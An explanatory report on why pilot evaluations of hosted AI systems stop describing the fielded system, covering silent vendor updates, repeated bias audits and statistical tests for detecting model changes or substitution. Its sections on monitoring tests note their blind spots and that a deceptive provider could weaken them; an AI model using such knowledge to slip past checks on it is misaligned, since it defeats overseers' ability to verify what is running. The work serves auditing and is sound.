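# Pilot-stage evaluations and the drift between tested and fielded AI systems

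## What a pilot tests and what can change afterwards

A pilot is a limited trial of an AI system that an organisation runs to decide whether to buy the system or expand its use. For example, a council might give a chatbot to one office for three months, count its errors, and sign a contract if there are few enough. Staff and residents then use the fielded system, which is the complete product in daily use, including its model, instructions, documents, filters and tools. Most of those parts can change after the pilot ends. Many current systems rely on large language models, which are programs that generate text. A small number of vendors train these models, and most buyers access them over the internet. In such systems, some parts change without the buyer doing anything, so the pilot's results gradually stop matching the system in use.

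### What a pilot is meant to prove

The UK Cabinet Office's *Testing and Piloting Services* (2021) distinguishes pilots from two earlier kinds of test. A proof of concept shows whether a product can work in a test environment. A "test and learn" exercise puts one or more prototypes into live use so that a department can decide what it wants, after which it may invite new bids. A pilot comes last, once the department has chosen its product. The department tries the product in one area or on one group of people to find practical problems before full rollout, which normally follows directly.

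On this strict view, a pilot should not be used to make the business case, but AI pilots often help to make it. The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) supported a set of departmental pilots called the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars. GDS's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) gives their aim as practical evidence for decisions about adopting AI at scale. American practice is looser still. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) counts as a pilot any use that an agency has deployed "in a limited test or pilot capacity".

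Procurement staff use a pilot's result to justify the contract. Assurance staff, who check a system against stated requirements, use it as evidence that the system is accurate, fair or secure enough. Both groups assume that the organisation will use the system it tested. That assumption is reasonable for a fleet of vans, but an AI system can change after the pilot.

It is a weaker one for hosted AI, partly because the buyer often cannot look inside the system it is testing. OMB's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 allows an agency without access to the code, model or data to test by querying the service and observing the outputs, or by giving test data to the vendor and getting results back. The agency ends up with a record of the answers that a model name returned to particular questions on particular dates. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), a study of how long fairness audits of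 language models stay accurate, uses the term "temporal validity" for the period over which such a result still describes what the name returns. The agency cannot tell from the result alone when that period has ended.

The same memorandum also allows a gap unrelated to vendors, because an agency can pilot a system before putting in place everything that full use requires. OMB requires minimum risk practices for AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It exempts pilots of limited scale and duration if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and the agency meets some further conditions.

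In a hypothetical pilot, a city tests a chatbot meant to advise residents on benefits. Staff ask it 1,000 questions from the city's helpline, and benefits officers mark 900 of the answers correct. If the questions are a random sample of those the helpline receives, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval around that score is about 88 to 92 per cent. This interval accounts for chance in which questions the staff drew, but not for changes to the chatbot.

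### The parts of the system

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes after deployment into three layers: the model, the system around it, and the surface where users interact with it. Each layer has several parts, and different people control them.

The core of the system is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine the text it produces. Only whoever holds the weights can change them, which for a hosted model is the vendor. A buyer that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines controls the weights itself, so they won't change without its knowledge. The city's chatbot uses a hosted model. The city might learn of new weights from a new model name or the vendor's published list of changes, but it might not learn of them at all.

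The same weights can also give different answers on different machines. One reason is numerical precision, since storing each weight in fewer bits makes a model cheaper to run but slightly changes its arithmetic. Abraham and Bucknall report that the hosting company Together AI serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a compact format, MXFP4, while another host, Groq, does not publish the precision it uses for the same model. Whoever runs the hardware chooses the precision, and the buyer usually cannot see it directly.

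The rest of the serving set-up, meaning the software that feeds requests to the model and collects its replies, is just as hard to see from outside. OpenAI's *Changelog* records the release of two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September 2026. Three days later, OpenAI fixed a bug in image encoding that had degraded how well both models understood pictures. The models kept their names, and OpenAI recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations. The fix improved the models, but it also made any image test results from those three days out of date.

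A router, software that picks which of several models will answer, may sit between the request and the model. The vendor controls it unless the buyer has built its own. A router can divide requests by difficulty or cost, and it can send requests for an old model to a newer one. No vendor in Abraham and Bucknall's sample discloses in its responses which route a request took.

The system prompt differs in that the city controls it. It is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message: use plain English, point to the right leaflet, never guess an entitlement. The city or its contractor writes the text and can see every edit if somebody keeps the old versions. That may not happen, because a web editor who softens a sentence may not think of this as modifying an AI system. Ready-made chatbot products also have a system prompt from the vendor, which customers normally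 cannot read.

Retrieval is the step in which the system searches a document collection and gives the model passages to answer from. The city decides which documents go in, so it will know when it replaces a leaflet, but it may not think about the search software. Many retrieval systems use an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that software can find passages close in meaning to a question. Providers retire embedding models too. Google Cloud's *Model versions* gives 1 April 2027 as the retirement date for four of the five it lists. Numbers from different embedding models are generally not comparable, so a buyer that switches has to rebuild the whole index. The chatbot may then find different passages for the same question even though the documents haven't changed.

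Tools are functions that the model can call, such as web search or a benefits calculator. The city picks its own tools, and the vendor controls any built-in ones. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on 28 May 2026 OpenAI removed canvas, a separate editing panel, from GPT-5.5 Instant. In the same update, it changed the style of the model's responses, in ChatGPT and in customers' own software, but kept the model name. Users tend to notice when a tool disappears, but they are less likely to notice a change in style.

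Safety filters are separate programs that check incoming messages or outgoing replies and block some of them. The vendor, a cloud company that resells the model, or the buyer can add one. Microsoft's Azure cloud applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own service lacks, according to Abraham and Bucknall, so the same model behaves differently depending on where the city buys it. A filter can also change while the model stays the same. Facchini notes that Anthropic put its model Fable 5 back into service on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. The buyer sees such a change as a few more refusals, and it is hard to tell whether the filter or the model is refusing.

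The interface can also change between the pilot and deployment. A vendor may offer the same model family through a chatbot and through a developer interface (an API), which lets a customer's own software send requests. The two can differ in model version, prompt and filters, and vendors seldom publish which version the chatbot is running. If a city lets its staff try the consumer chatbot and then buys access through the API, it may be using a different system from the one it tested from the first day of deployment.

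### Snapshots, aliases and drift

Much of what a buyer can know depends on whether its code names a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a model version that the vendor intends to keep the same, with a fixed identifier such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias is a general name that the vendor points to newer versions over time. OpenAI moved its alias "chat-latest" to a new version four times between late June and late November 2026.

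The two kinds of name can look alike. At Anthropic, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias and "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot, because the company changed its naming scheme between those releases. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes the confusion as a common misconception. Sometimes the buyer's settings determine whether the model changes. Microsoft's *Model versions* lists three update policies for models on Azure. Under the first, the model changes whenever Microsoft sets a new default version, and under the second, it changes only when the current version retires. Under the third, it never changes, and the service stops working on the retirement date. An official who accepted a setting during the pilot may have unknowingly decided how long the pilot's results would apply.

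Using a snapshot gives only partial protection against change. Anthropic promises fixed weights for each identifier but warns that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the rules for picking each next word) can still change and occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Snapshots are also retired. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a shutdown date of 11 December 2026 for gpt-5-2025-08-07, sixteen months after the date in the model's name.

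Facchini distinguishes two kinds of change by the vendor. In version drift, the vendor changes how it serves a model, such as its filters, default settings or infrastructure, but the name still refers to the same model. In product drift, the vendor replaces, redirects or retires the model behind the name. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Abraham and Bucknall treat a cut in numerical precision as a change to the model itself, but the vendor may well still consider it the same model, in which case version drift is the better label.

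A silent update is a change that affects users' results and that nobody has publicly tied to a named version and date. Either kind of drift can be silent or announced. If the vendor publishes the date an alias moved and the version it moved to, the move is product drift but is not silent, even if no one at the city reads the notice.

### The chatbot's first year

In the invented city, the year after the pilot goes like this.

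| Month | Change | Who makes it | What the city can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The alias moves to a newer model | Vendor | A line in the vendor's changelog; the name in the city's code stays the same |
| 5 | A new prompt makes the tone warmer | City web team | The full edit, if the team kept the old text |
| 7 | A rebuilt index uses a new embedding model | City's contractor | The list of documents, but not which passages each question now brings up |
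| 9 | A new filter blocks personal financial advice | Vendor | More refusals, some of them to ordinary questions about savings limits |
| 12 | The original model retires | Vendor | A shutdown notice |

The first and last rows are product drift, and the filter change is version drift. The prompt and index changes are neither, because the city and its contractor made them themselves. The distinction doesn't matter to a resident asking about housing support, who in every case gets an answer from a system that no one has tested as a whole.

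Suppose the city now gives the chatbot the same 1,000 questions, and it again answers 900 correctly. Perhaps 70 answers that were right in the pilot are now wrong, and 70 that were wrong are now right. The first 70 are new errors, and they make up about one in thirteen of the questions the chatbot had passed. The city can find them only by comparing the answers case by case, which is why teams keep a regression set, a fixed set of test cases that they run again after every change. (Language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a few of the 70 might have flipped with no change at all.) The city also needs a re-evaluation trigger, which is an event, date or measurement that obliges someone to do the testing. Without one, the first check comes after five changes, and if the score has dropped to 860, nobody can tell which change caused the drop.

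### When the users or the rules change instead

A pilot's results can become outdated even if the system doesn't change. Suppose the government raises the savings limit for a benefit in April, but the city's leaflet still gives the old figure. Chatbot answers that were correct in March are now wrong, though no part of the chatbot has changed. The way people ask questions can also change. The pilot questions might come from the helpline, where callers explain themselves at some length, while six months later most users type half-sentences on their phones.

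The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) addresses both problems. It advises evaluators to consider how far their findings will hold over time, because AI systems may evolve and their users may change their behaviour. It also advises them to specify which AI model they used and how. This advice is sound, but a model name alone identifies only one of the parts above, and an alias does not reliably identify even that.

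The city needs to know which kind of change has happened because the remedies differ. An outdated leaflet needs replacing, while a worse model may call for a different model or vendor. In principle, the city can tell these changes apart with two comparisons. It can run the pilot's questions through today's system, leaving out any whose right answer has changed. A lasting difference in the score then points to the system. The city can also run today's questions through the pilot's system to see how much of the difference comes from the users and the rules. This second comparison requires the old prompt, index and model. The city could have kept copies of the prompt and index, but the vendor switched off the model in month 12.

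## Repeated audits of the same model name, and tests for hidden changes

The city could have found its 70 new errors by asking its chatbot the old questions again. Researchers have done much the same with public models, sending the same prompts to the same model name on two dates and comparing the answers. Others have built cheap statistical tests for whether a model's output has changed at all. A repeated audit measures something a buyer cares about, but it takes thousands of calls. The cheapest of the statistical tests can run every hour for less than a dollar a year, but an alarm doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse.

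### The 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions

The best-known early comparison is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. They gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models ChatGPT then used. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, and the share of its code that ran without edits fell from 52 to 10 per cent.

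Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that part of the drop came from how the answers were formatted. The June version put its code inside the formatting marks that chat programs use to display code, and the test ran the whole reply, so correct programs failed. The first version of the prime-number test contained only primes. Narayanan and Kapoor added composite numbers and found that the model's default guess had changed, not that it had lost mathematical skill. The March version nearly always answered "prime", and the June version nearly always answered "composite".

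A change of format still matters to a buyer whose software reads the replies, but it needs a different fix than a loss of skill does. The study compared two snapshots with separate dated names, gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613. The results show that the behavior behind an alias can change a lot in three months. Checking whether a snapshot stays the same would require testing one snapshot twice, which the study did not do.

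### One snapshot, a year apart

Facchini ran such a test in an audit of how language models treat startup founders. Each prompt contained a short startup pitch and a profile of the founder, and asked the model whether to invest and how many euros. Within each comparison, only the founder changed. The founder had one of 36 names, three for each combination of two genders and six origins, and had studied either at an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or at a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Combining the 36 names with the six universities gave 216 profiles. Facchini sent each profile 25 times, so one run of one model took 5,400 calls.

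The runs took place on 14 September 2025, on 14 September 2026 and five weeks after that, and totalled 248,400 calls over 13 months. By the second date, three of the four original models were no longer available to Facchini. Vendors had retired two, and a hosting company had withdrawn the third from the service Facchini used. Only OpenAI's snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under its old name. The 2026 prompt file matched Facchini's saved 2025 file byte for byte, so changes to the prompts cannot explain any difference in the answers.

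The table gives the nine effects that Facchini measured for this snapshot. They are in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average amounts divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the amounts. A d of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. Each origin is compared with founders who have White American names, and each country with founders from US universities.

| Effect on the amount | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 | p for the one-year change, by name, corrected |
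|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite education | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.585 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 1.000 |
| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.131 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 | 0.790 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 1.000 |
| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 1.000 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 1.000 |
| Chinese university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.312 |
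| British university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.609 |

Taken together, the nine effects differed between the two Septembers (F(9,35) = 3.29, p = 0.005). If nothing had changed, differences at least this large would turn up about once in 200 attempts. But no single effect differed significantly after the analysis corrected for testing nine effects and treated the founder's name as the unit of evidence.

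The choice of unit makes a big difference. If each call counts as a separate observation, the fall in the elite-education premium (p = 0.029 after correction) and the disappearance of the premium for French names (p < 0.001) are both significant. That analysis is right for a question about these 36 names, but a conclusion about French names in general would rest on only six names, no matter how many times the study repeats each one.

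The stricter analysis also has little power. At the level of names, the design had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of 0.18 in the elite premium, so it would usually miss a real change of 0.10. Further tests could rule out a change of 0.20 in that premium, but not one of 0.10. The high p-values in the last column are therefore not evidence that the individual effects did not change.

The elite premium fell from about €17,000 to about €13,000. A 2025 audit finding that the model favours graduates of elite universities would still have been right a year later, but a certified figure for the size of the gap might not have been.

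Facchini cannot say what caused the change, partly because the program that sent the 2025 calls did not store the model name that the vendor reported serving. Billing records support the identity of the other three models from that month, but OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far, so the evidence for GPT-4.1 is the program's code. Better records would not have settled the cause either, because outputs alone cannot distinguish version drift from product drift. Facchini therefore claims only that the outputs returned under that model name had changed.

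### How much a model moves in five weeks

The third round of calls gives some idea of the ordinary noise in these measurements. GPT-4.1's elite premium rose only from 0.37 to 0.38 in five weeks, which makes noise a less likely explanation for its change over the year. The current models from DeepSeek and Mistral showed no change that remained significant after correction.

Two other models were less steady. The premium in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, a change that remains significant after correction, even at the level of names (p = 0.009). The premium in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol halved, from 0.34 to 0.17, though this change is not significant under the stricter test. Its premium had also risen within a single run in September, from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second.

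Both models' results therefore changed more in five weeks than GPT-4.1's did in a year. Their vendors may have changed something, or single runs of these models may vary more than the confidence intervals suggest. Facchini retested each model only once, which is too few times to tell. The same problem affects any before-and-after comparison with one run on each side, including a pilot followed by one check a year later. Running the test twice in the same week would be an easy way to find out how much results ordinarily vary.

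### The successors

When a vendor retires a model, a city using it will usually move to the vendor's next one, so Facchini also compared each of the four original models with its successor. Taken together, the nine effects differed between the two models in all four pairs. But the preference for elite graduates was positive in all 16 runs on the original pitch, across five vendors.

The DeepSeek pair shows why a buyer should not apply an old audit to a newer model. The older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often, but the difference in amounts between funded elite founders and other funded founders fell to about €9,400. A rule based only on those amounts would have recorded an improvement.

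For Mistral, the gap fell from about 24,000 to about 20,000 euros, while Cohen's d rose from 0.23 to 0.51. Cohen's d divides the gap by the spread of the amounts, and the newer model's amounts were much less spread out. Judged by Cohen's d alone, the bias would misleadingly appear to have doubled.

Three of the four successors ran a year after their originals, so any difference in those pairs could come from the new model or from other changes during that year. Only the OpenAI pair ran on the same day. Its successor's premium was about €12,000 larger, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction (p = 0.60).

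The third study varied the startup, asking six models to judge six pitches, from delivery software to second-hand children's clothing. The elite premium held in 33 of the 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. For each of the other five models, the largest premium was between 1.6 and 2.7 times the smallest, whereas GPT-4.1's premium on the original pitch had shrunk by only about a fifth in a year. The choice of pitch may therefore have mattered more than the passage of time, although every model saw the pitches in the same order, so the two effects can't be cleanly separated.

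### The theory of evidence anchoring

Facchini uses these results to build a theory of when an audit still counts as evidence. According to the theory, this depends on whether the audited property belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, and on who controls changes to the model. The studies cover only the case where the property belongs to the class and a vendor controls the model. Facchini makes four propositions about that case.

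According to the first proposition, a property of the whole class persists when the vendor changes the model. The elite premium fits, and so does a smaller preference for female founders, which was also positive in all 16 runs. Facchini attributes this to models learning from similar data, in which investors have rewarded elite degrees. The premium for French names does not fit, since it disappeared from a model that kept its name. Treating that premium as a property of a single model rather than the class risks making the proposition circular, because persistence would be the only sign of which properties belong to the class. The proposition would be more convincing if someone named the persistent properties in advance. Facchini did this for the elite premium in the third study by stating its direction in a written plan before collecting the data.

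The second proposition is that evidence about a specific model expires when the vendor changes that model, whether or not the property persists. The pattern of nine effects and the four successor pairs support this. But the prediction is easy to meet, because it requires only that results differ, in any direction and by any amount, and with thousands of calls almost any two models will differ somewhere. How soon evidence expires also depends on how precise the claim was. The finding of a preference for elite graduates held for the full 13 months, but the €17,000 estimate of its size probably held for less than 12.

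The third proposition is that nobody outside the vendor can see the expiry in the audit or in the model's responses, and that no vendor is bound to announce it. Facchini's reading of vendors' contracts and notice periods supports the part about announcements. From 2026, every call recorded which model the vendor reported serving, and that name always matched the one requested, even while Claude Fable 5.1's results shifted. A single response does not reveal the expiry, but a large enough sample can, as the tests described below show, so the proposition is too strong if it means that outsiders have no way to notice.

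The last proposition is that an organisation relying on such an audit is accountable for a model it does not control, while its evidence may describe a version that no longer exists. This follows from the other three propositions, and Facchini argues for it without testing it.

Facchini also discloses writing the theory in its present form after collecting the data from both Septembers. The first two studies can therefore show only that the theory fits the data, which is a weaker result than a successful prediction.

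### A GPT-4o experiment that reversed

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports a far more dramatic result from another repeated experiment. It studied software agents that adjust their own prompts to suit the preferences of a language model that judges their answers. The agent chooses among 11 styles of instruction, such as "solve step by step" or "use analogies". The judge compares each answer with a standard one, and the agent then gives more weight to styles that win and less to styles that lose.

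Liu wanted to know whether habits learned on one kind of task carry over to another. The measure is a coupling coefficient,

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert w_{A\to B} - w_B\rVert}{\lVert w_B\rVert}$$

where $w_B$ is the set of weights after training on task B alone, and $w_{A\to B}$ is the set after training on A and then B. A value of zero means that the earlier training left no trace. With the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as judge, eight runs in May 2026 gave an average of 1.176, with values from 0.74 to 1.74. Eight runs in June with the same protocol gave exactly zero every time. Liu concludes that a silent update by OpenAI is "the only plausible explanation".

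Other explanations are more plausible. Because the agent picks its styles at random, even a judge with completely different tastes should produce two slightly different sets of weights and a coefficient near, but not exactly, zero. Exact zeros in all eight runs look more like the result of weights that never changed, which would happen if the judge's replies came back empty or in a form the program could not read. In another experiment in the same paper, GPT-4o produced perfectly even weights and an accuracy of zero, and Liu excluded that result as a "data artifact".

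The route to the model raises a further doubt. Both batches went through api2d, a proxy service that passes requests on to OpenAI, so a fault or a swapped model at the proxy would have looked the same to Liu as a change at OpenAI. On 27 June, Liu ran the same snapshot through a different service, DMXAPI, and the strong coupling was back, at 1.254 over five runs. If OpenAI had altered the snapshot, it would have had to undo the alteration within weeks. (The paper calls a run through DMXAPI an official replication in one place and elsewhere states that nobody attempted one.)

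So the episode is weak evidence of a silent update at OpenAI, but it shows how easily a buyer who goes through an intermediary could blame the wrong company. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests whether an intermediary has substituted another model by comparing an endpoint (one model at one service's address) with a stored fingerprint of the advertised model. Keeping the judge's raw replies from June would probably have settled Liu's case in minutes.

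### Comparing two batches of answers

Most tests for hidden changes rest on one idea. Since a model's answers vary anyway, a single different one proves nothing. The tester has to show that answers from two dates differ by more than answers from the same date differ among themselves. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a procedure that needs nothing but the text of the answers:

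1. Choose 20 to 25 prompts, ideally close to the real task.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from a reference, which can be the same service on an earlier date or a trusted copy of the model.
3. Collect the same number from the service today, with the same settings.
4. Measure how much more alike the answers are within each batch than between the two batches.
5. Shuffle the answers between the batches many times and repeat the measurement. If the real value exceeds 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, conclude that the two batches come from different distributions.

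The measurement in step 4 is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

$$\mathrm{MMD} = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2\,E[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the old batch, $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the new one, and $k$ is a score for how similar two answers to the same prompt are. Gao and colleagues tried several scores and got the best results from a simple one. It counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose two old answers agree at 12 positions on average, two new ones also agree at 12, but an old and a new one agree at only 9. The discrepancy is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If nothing had changed, it would be close to zero.

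To find out how often the test works, Gao and colleagues altered open-weight models in known ways, such as by storing the weights in fewer bits or adding a hidden watermark to the text. With ten answers per prompt and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test caught a median of 77.4 per cent of the alterations. It nearly always detected when one model had replaced another, except between close relatives such as two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, where it succeeded about three times in four. It also detected extra training on computer code using prompts unrelated to code.

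They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, run by nine companies in the summer of 2024, against the weights that Meta had published, and 11 differed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its version of one Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that alters the output. One was Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Liang co-founded Together AI, and the paper declares this conflict of interest.

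Later work has adapted the idea. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same statistic to an agent's choice of tools, counting two observations as similar only if the agent got the same kind of request and chose the same option. *DiFR* (2025) describes a variant for testers who have their own copy of the model. The tester takes one answer from the service and about 100 from the copy, then checks where the service's token ranks among the probabilities the copy assigns. If the two models match, the ranks should be spread evenly.

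### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

Collecting a few hundred answers is affordable once, but not every hour. Log probabilities are a cheaper way to check for changes. Before a model picks its next token, it calculates a probability for every candidate, and some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. These numbers carry far more information than the chosen token alone.

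Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a prompt consisting of the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, together with its log probabilities. The numbers wobble even when nothing has changed, because the other requests a server is handling at the time slightly affect its arithmetic. So they repeat the request and average each token's log probability on each side. The test statistic is the average absolute gap between the two sets of averages:

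$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $n$ is the number of different tokens seen and $\bar a_i$ is the average for token $i$ on each date. Shuffling then gives a p-value, as before.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a way to detect changes to a model without log probabilities. Fewer than a quarter of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, return these. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its tokens, to zero, so the model nearly always gives the same first word when a prompt is repeated. For a few prompts, however, two words are almost exactly tied as the most likely, and the model returns sometimes one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then returns only one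 of them. The paper calls such prompts border inputs. It proves that, as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become almost impossible to detect from an ordinary prompt and extremely easy to detect from a border input.

To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. The tester then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference, and later needs only three new answers to each. One prompt would be too few, because an unchanged model that is equally likely to give either of two words will give the same word three times in a row a quarter of the time, which would make it look as though it had changed.

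The table compares four methods. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a test rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5. The costs assume hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Test | What the tester compares | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Share of correct answers | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |
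| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities for one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | First word of the answer to five prompts | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The first three scores come from the 2025 paper, which tested 290 altered versions of five small models. The last score comes from the 2026 paper and is not strictly comparable, because that paper used nine models and some subtler changes. Model equality testing does worse here than in its original trials, partly because these benchmarks contain many very small alterations, including a single extra training step.

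### What monitoring has found on real services

Chauvin and colleagues tracked log probabilities hourly on 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months of 2025. They found 37 suspected changes, or a little under one per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable because the weights are published. They set a high threshold for flagging a change because nobody outside the providers knew whether a model had really changed. When they asked providers about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

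They found no changes on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints. One of these was gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the snapshot in Liu's experiment, which stayed steady from June to December 2025. They detected a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure during the same months. These results count somewhat against the idea that OpenAI routinely alters its snapshots in secret. But they cover only the first few months of Facchini's year and none of the weeks that Liu studied, so they cannot settle either case.

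Chauvin and colleagues used border inputs to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days in early 2026 and found eight lasting changes. That is more than two per endpoint per year, though the rate comes from a short period and a different sample. The sample excluded expensive models, so the rate is weak evidence about the leading ones. At these endpoints' low prices, hourly checks would have cost about 52 cents a year each. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight changes. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer and quite different one with 14 billion.

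### Audits for a substituted model

A buyer may also suspect that the service has never run the model it advertises. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested the available methods for checking this. Most failed to detect one common way to save money, which is to serve a compressed, lower-precision copy of the advertised model.

Programs that learn to recognise a model's writing style can tell different models apart about 98 per cent of the time, but they scored only about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, when comparing an original with its compressed copy. Asking the model directly was also unreliable, as fewer than 5 per cent of questions about its size or compression got a reliable answer. Comparing answers word for word is too strict. Even with randomness switched off, commercial services never exactly matched a local copy of the same model across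 100 questions, so this check would flag services that had not changed the model at all.

Model equality testing also worked less well for Cai and colleagues than for Gao and colleagues. On smaller models it detected fewer than 20 per cent of compressed copies. When only a fifth of the answers came from a compressed copy of a larger model, it did no better than chance. A buyer should therefore try the test on a known change of the size that matters before relying on it. Log probabilities gave the strongest signal, but they can be used only where the service returns them and the auditor has a reference copy, which rules out proprietary models. A provider trying to deceive its customers could weaken most of these checks.

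Cai and colleagues see more promise in hardware that runs the model in a sealed area of the chip and lets the customer verify which software and weights are in use. In their trial, the hardware reduced total output by less than 3 per cent when the server was busy, but providers would have to choose to offer it.

### What an alarm leaves open

None of these tests measures whether the answers got worse. The more sensitive the test, the more harmless changes it detects. Log-probability tracking can detect a single extra training step but cannot distinguish a new model from a new graphics chip. One of its 37 alarms probably came from a superficial change in how a service turns tokens into text, since the probabilities had not changed.

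Gao and colleagues used a set of programming problems to test whether the statistical distance between two versions of a model was linked to a difference in quality. The distance accounted for about 39 per cent of the variation in the gap between their scores (R² = 0.392). In several cases the distance was large but the scores were nearly equal, often because both versions failed almost every problem in different ways. Cai and colleagues found that compression barely changed most benchmark scores. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 78.2 per cent on a general knowledge test, and its compressed copy scored 77.8. One exception was the 8-billion-parameter version, whose score on a mathematics test fell from 20.4 to 15.2 per cent.

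The absence of an alarm is also limited evidence that a system hasn't changed. A probe that looks at one token can miss a change that makes answers shorter, and it tests only the part of the system it reaches. If the city sent the letter "x" straight to its vendor every hour, it might detect the vendor's new model in month 2, but it would miss the rebuilt index in month 7 because the probe doesn't search the documents. After an alarm in month 2, someone would still have to grade the chatbot's answers to find out whether residents were getting worse advice.

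## Experiments that change the model, the prompt or the retrieved documents

To learn which change had made the chatbot's answers better or worse, the city would have to alter one part of the system and keep the others the same, because grading the answers would not identify the cause. Researchers have run such experiments on models, prompts and search software. The average score often moves by a few points while a much larger share of individual answers changes.

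### Two points better, 100 outcomes different

Suppose the vendor's new model answers 920 of the city's 1,000 questions correctly, up from 900 with the old one, while the prompt and documents stay the same. The new model fixes 60 old errors and makes 40 new ones. If each question came from a different resident, 100 people would get a different outcome, although accuracy rose by only two percentage points. Going back to the old model would remove the 40 new errors but bring back the 60 old ones.

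The two averages aren't enough to work out this split. The new model gets 80 questions wrong, and anywhere from 0 to 80 of those could be new errors. It fixed 20 more errors than it introduced, so between 20 and 180 outcomes could have changed.

Researchers report the rate of new errors in two ways. The 40 new errors are 4 per cent of all 1,000 questions and 4.4 per cent of the 900 that the old model got right. The two rates are close here because the old model got most questions right. If it had got only 300 right, the same 40 errors would still be 4 per cent of all questions, but 13 per cent of those it got right.

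A broader measure is the outcome-change rate, which Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define as

$$D = \Pr[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)]$$

where $x$ is a request drawn from those the system receives, and $g_t(x)$ is the outcome that version $t$ of the system gives it. If the outcome is "correct" or "incorrect", the city's D is 100/1,000, or 0.10. Abbas and colleagues have coarser outcomes in mind, such as whether the system answers, declines, passes the request to a person or authorises an action. On that definition, the city's D would be zero if both models attempted every question. They acknowledge that D misses changes in what an answer says, and that a value above zero is a reason to look at the affected requests, not a failure in itself.

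D also counts fixes and new errors alike, so a model that made 60 new errors and fixed 40 would score 0.10 too. If the outcome is correctness, D doesn't count a change from one wrong answer to another. Like the repeated audits, it needs a second run of the same version as a baseline, because if a model gets a question right half the time, its outcomes on that question will differ in half of all pairs of runs.

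### Model upgrades

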